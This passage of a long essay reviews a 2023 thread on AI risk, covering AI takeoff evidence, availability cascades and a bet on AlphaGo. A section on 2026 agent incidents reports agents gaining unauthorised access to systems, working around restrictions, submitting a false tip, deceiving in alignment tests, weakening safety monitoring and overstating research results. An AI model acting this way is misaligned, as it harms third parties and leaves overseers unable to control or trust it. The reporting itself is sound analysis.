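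gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. A delay like that would exaggerate the contrast, because it makes the earlier line flatter as well as the later one steeper. Spread over the whole period, the fall comes to a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. If gw is right, the steep part should flatten out once OpenAI has caught up.

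Loss is also only one measure. Lorica notes that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR note of 5 December about the reverse case, in which OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broader measures of capability didn't. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

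Epoch AI tested the loop more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It gave models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. At least on this task, AI could evidently do much of the research work but could not replace the people who have the ideas.

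So far, the takeoff has been gradual enough for people to use and study each generation of models, as Eden expected, but that may change. In *AI #195* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. Christiano had just warned of the same possibility on a podcast. If they did arrive that soon, the takeoff would probably be fast by Christiano's own definition, because world output is nowhere near doubling over four years.

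### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents caused the kind of survivable accidents Eden had hoped people would learn from. During tests in July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform, and some later gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own research computers. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

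These failures came to light, though not always quickly. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report one of them, which is a long time if the whole takeoff might last "months-years".

In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI caught them before release, which supports Eden's case. But the problems also suggest that whatever had kept earlier models within acceptable limits didn't carry over reliably to a newer one. In October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents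 had weakened its safety monitoring.

Mowshowitz argued in 2023 that checks before training could work, while checks before release might come too late, because a dangerous system would already exist. Shelving a finished model is a check before release. Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it isn't clear evidence of learning from accidents. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* (2026) that Anthropic took such steps unilaterally. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

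A longer delay would probably need several companies to act together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that laboratories wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to collaborate. But a limit on loss would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

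## Social pressure, the AlphaGo bet and the advice not to panic

Many people Eden respected believed that AGI was close and would probably kill everyone. In posts 45 to 57, he tried to explain how they could have come to agree on this without good evidence. He thought the belief had spread through his circle like a contagion, starting with publicity from DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns. AI companies attract investment by making their work sound momentous, and safety organisations attract donations by making it sound dangerous, so both had a reason to pass the belief on. People who disagreed suffered socially. The engineers Eden had spoken to did not think AGI was imminent.

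### What a cascade can show

Eden called this an "availability cascade", a term that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced in 1999. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so a claim seems more plausible the more often they hear it. Some then repeat it because they take their friends' belief as evidence, and others because they don't want to be the odd one out, so other people hear it more often too. A claim can spread this way even if nobody lies and the original evidence is thin. But true claims also spread this way, and Eden conceded that none of this shows that the argument for doom is wrong.

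Social pressure does give a reason to discount agreement. If ten friends have each studied the question and concluded that AGI is near, their agreement is strong evidence. If one of them read an announcement from DeepMind and the other nine trusted that friend, their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion. But someone who has checked the argument personally learns nothing new about it by finding out that the other nine are conformists.

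Mowshowitz made the related point in *AI #2* that if everyone says the king is healthy, he probably is, unless people who say otherwise keep disappearing. By Eden's account, the pressure in his circle was on optimists, but elsewhere it was mostly on people who worried about AI. Mowshowitz described critics who dismissed the worriers as nerdy, low-status or badly adjusted, and observed that people who warn of a disaster look foolish if somebody prevents it. More recently, according to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, the White House official Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". People should therefore probably discount some of the agreement around them, whether they are rationalists in Berkeley who hear that AGI is near or officials in Washington who hear that it isn't.

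The argument about money has the same limits. Two months after Eden's thread, Weiss-Blatt (2023) made a harsher version of the argument in *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business*, accusing campaigners of frightening people with monstrous AI and dubious survey statistics. Some organisations do raise money this way, but Yudkowsky was making his case long before there was much money in it. Engineers whose salaries depend on building AI also have a reason to think it is safe or far off.

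Some people who took the danger seriously shared Eden's worry about conformity. The day after the thread, Mowshowitz published an advice column, *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), in which he recalled people who had upended their lives over confident beliefs that made little physical sense. He blamed this largely on a "local social information cascade" and asked readers to consider whether it was happening again. In a later LessWrong discussion, Nina Panickssery supported caution about AI but found it "a little worrying" that a community so widely shared a strong belief in doom.

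The social penalty for dissent is harder to establish. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* describes the response to the blogger's "coming-out post" about no longer being a doomer as hundreds of comments, most of them very good. The penalty in that case was mild, but strangers' comments on a blog are a poor guide to how friends would react, which is what Eden dreaded.

### The bet on AlphaGo

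Eden's main story about his own circle is about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Computers had beaten the best chess players in the 1990s but were still far behind at Go. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and DeepMind then challenged Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, to five games in Seoul in March 2016 for a $1 million prize. David Silver, one of the program's creators, said in an article by Gibney (2016) that he hadn't put any money on the match.

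Eden says he made a bet on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, with Yudkowsky taking the other side, and that Yudkowsky expected one player or the other to sweep. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that AlphaGo won the first three games. Lee won the fourth after playing a brilliant 78th move, which AlphaGo followed with a mistake. AlphaGo then won a close fifth game to take the match 4–1.

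Yudkowsky has confirmed part of this. In January 2017, commenting on a post by the economist Bryan Caplan, he wrote that he had lost two "multi-thousand-dollar bets" the previous year, one of them against AlphaGo. He didn't say who won that bet, so the comment fits Eden's account but could refer to a bet with somebody else.

He added that he had bet on the same side as the superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The wider crowd disagreed with him. On the eve of the match, users of two public forecasting sites gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance of winning, although a commenter on one of them, Good Judgment Open, was discussing an estimate of only 8 percent. Eden's bet was therefore sensible but not especially daring, unless he made it before January, when DeepMind announced its victory over the European champion.

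Eden's memory of the sweep is less reliable. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, quotes a tweet he had sent while the first game still seemed in doubt. He wrote that he would be most surprised for either player "to win by three games instead of four or five". He must have meant the number of games won, because nobody can finish exactly four games ahead in a match of five. So he least expected 3–2, and thought both 4–1 and 5–0 more likely. Yudkowsky may have told Eden something stronger in private.

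Yudkowsky's expectation followed from his view that the gap between human and superhuman skill is tiny. DeepMind had set the match date in advance, so AlphaGo was unlikely to be within that gap when the match began. He later wrote that there had been a time when AI and the best Go players were about equal, "and it was a week in late January".

Yudkowsky wrote most of the essay after the second game and posted it during the third, when AlphaGo looked unbeatable. He argued that people could no longer recognise its mistakes, since any move that looked bad was probably one they didn't understand. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note at the top saying that AlphaGo's loss had "at least partially invalidated" the essay. He now suspected that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", and thought people might be able to find and exploit a strong program's flaws for longer than he had expected.

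### What one lost game shows

Eden took the lost game as a sign that the distance between human and superhuman skill is larger than Yudkowsky believed. One game can't support much of a conclusion about this. Suppose AlphaGo had the same chance of winning each game, whatever had happened in the others. These are the chances of each winning score:

| AlphaGo's chance in each game | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
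|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 26% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 41% | 20% |
| 95% | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

A 4–1 result is unsurprising whether the winner is slightly better than Lee or would beat him 19 times out of 20. It is real evidence only against the winner being almost unbeatable, because the result is eight or nine times more likely for a player that wins 80 percent of its games against Lee than for one that wins 99 percent.

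Later matches are more informative. Within a year, a new version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. In 2017 DeepMind reported that a program trained entirely by playing against itself had won 100 games to none against the version that played Lee. The best human had a reasonable chance against AlphaGo in an ordinary game for months at most, so Yudkowsky was roughly right about Go.

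Go programs still had exploitable bugs in February 2023, the month of Eden's thread, when an American amateur named Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program much stronger than the one Lee had faced. Eden could fairly have cited this as proof that a superhuman system can be beaten. But Pelrine used a tactic that another program had found by playing KataGo over and over, and people facing a dangerous AI might not get so many attempts.

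Go is also unusually easy to practise, because a program can play itself millions of times and every game ends with a clear winner. Running a company or a laboratory offers no comparable way to practise, so AI might well pass through the human range more slowly at those tasks.

### Fashion or evidence

Eden also suspected that AlphaGo's publicity, more than its technical importance, had persuaded people who used to doubt that AGI was near. But the match came about a decade earlier than many people had predicted, as Hassabis pointed out. Anyone who had made that prediction should have concluded that machine learning was advancing faster than they thought, though they had less reason to conclude much about AGI.

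Not everyone deferred to Yudkowsky, either. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, a LessWrong discussion from the time of the match, one reader thought that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether his research institute should rethink its approach. The reader saw AlphaGo as a reason to take AI more seriously and Yudkowsky somewhat less seriously. One wouldn't expect that from someone who had merely adopted Yudkowsky's belief.

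To tell whether his friends were following evidence or fashion, Eden would have needed to know what each of them had expected beforehand, and whether they changed their minds when the evidence arrived or when their friends changed theirs. He doesn't give this information. In hindsight, the people who moved their forecasts earlier after AlphaGo were closer to the truth than those who didn't.

The same difficulty arises with professional researchers. In 2022, AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2060. Eden's engineers were quite typical. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the date had moved to 2047. In between, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, received enormous publicity, and done things that earlier systems couldn't.

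The typical researcher was still far from Yudkowsky's view. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* cited a median estimate of a 5 percent chance of doom from a survey of thousands of experts published in 2024. Yet between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers in the late-2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. These answers are three years old and predate AI agents that can do a day's skilled work in software.

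More recently, some people have explained why they changed their minds. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Carlini wrote to his "past self" of five years earlier, who hadn't been worried. He explained that growing more optimistic about what the technology could do had made him more pessimistic about its effects. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes finding Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but staying sceptical deep down until the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Kuran and Sunstein would recognise this reaction, since a vivid event had removed doubts that years of reading hadn't. But the break-in was also good evidence about how agents behave.

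The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. Eden would presumably point out that the institute has an interest in that answer. People can also want AI regulated like medicines because of jobs, fraud or their children's chatbots, so the finding doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to kill them.

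### The advice

In posts 58 to 64, Eden told 99 percent of his readers to think about AI less. He appealed to the Stoic teaching that people should concern themselves with what they can control, since most people can't control what AI laboratories do. He urged readers to keep their long-term plans, and he advised those who still felt sure disaster was near to write down their predictions and check them a year later.

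Worried people have given much the same personal advice. Mowshowitz thought AGI would very likely destroy everything of value if it came reasonably soon, but he still told readers to save money, have children if they wanted them, and avoid large debts apart from a mortgage. Even someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2050 could easily be alive when a ten-year loan comes due. He recalled that RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war hadn't paid into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them.

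Others live this way. The blogger jefftk, in *Personal AI Planning*, expects that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years and takes this into account in his work on detecting dangerous pathogens, but he still saves for retirement and books dance performances more than a year ahead. By contrast, Jurkovic, in *Mourning a life without AI*, looked at his one pair of winter boots and thought that he would probably never buy another. If he is wrong, he can easily buy new boots, but it would be much harder to make up twenty years of missed savings or to have children two decades late.

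Telling nearly everyone to think less about AI is more questionable. In *AI #2*, Mowshowitz imagined an all-knowing oracle telling him that AI, if built, had exactly a 10 percent chance of wiping out everything of value. He would consider this great news, but not a reason to stop working on the problem, because a risk that size "kind of should dominate" our thinking. He distinguished it from "Pascal's mugging", in which someone uses the threat of an enormous loss to demand attention for a tiny probability, such as 0.001 percent. He agreed that such tiny probabilities shouldn't take over people's thinking. But 10 percent is comparable to many risks that people insure against, and with eight billion people alive it amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

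He wasn't answering Eden, and Eden could accept all of it. A risk can deserve a lot of society's attention even if most individuals can do nothing useful about it, just as most people needn't think about asteroids as long as some astronomers do. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he can't tell whether they consider it negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. Both views seem unreasonable to him. Eden instead thinks that the danger is real but probably decades away, and that his readers mostly can't affect it.

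The weak point in Eden's advice is the claim about control. No single voter can regulate AI, but governments do respond to large numbers of voters, and if 99 percent of people took his advice, politicians would hear about AI mainly from the companies that sell it. As Mowshowitz noted, a person also needs far less certainty to raise the alarm in public than to stake their finances on doom. *Raising children on the eve of AI* similarly qualifies C. S. Lewis's 1948 advice that if an atomic bomb is coming, it should find people "doing sensible and human things". The piece finds the passage useful but says it gives too little weight to trying hard to prevent the disaster.

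Eden also had an unusual audience. He exempted AI researchers from his advice, but many of his other followers could have moved into policy, security or safety work. His advice is good for an anxious reader with no such prospects, but it could be a serious mistake for a talented 22-year-old choosing a career, even at a probability of doom far below Mowshowitz's. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes at length, puts the chance at 2.6 percent and calls himself an optimist by the standards of people who have studied the question, but he still encourages readers to work on alignment.

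The suggestion to write down predictions is excellent, but it works badly for predicting doom. Surviving another year is weak evidence about a 10 percent risk spread over decades, and nobody will be around to score the forecast if it comes true. Yudkowsky and Caplan got around the second problem in 2017 by having Caplan pay $100 up front in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. But Caplan saw it mainly as a bet on interest rates, and Yudkowsky said it didn't necessarily reflect a firm belief. It is more useful to predict developments that should come earlier, such as which jobs AI will be able to do by a given date or how much companies will spend on it.

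As of December 2026, Eden is not known to have revisited the thread or his view of AI risk. His known later remarks on AI are his August 2023 joke about search and a quip from May that year, which *AI #11* records. He replied "roll to disbelieve" to someone's claim of a 500 percent return from having AI trade on news headlines.
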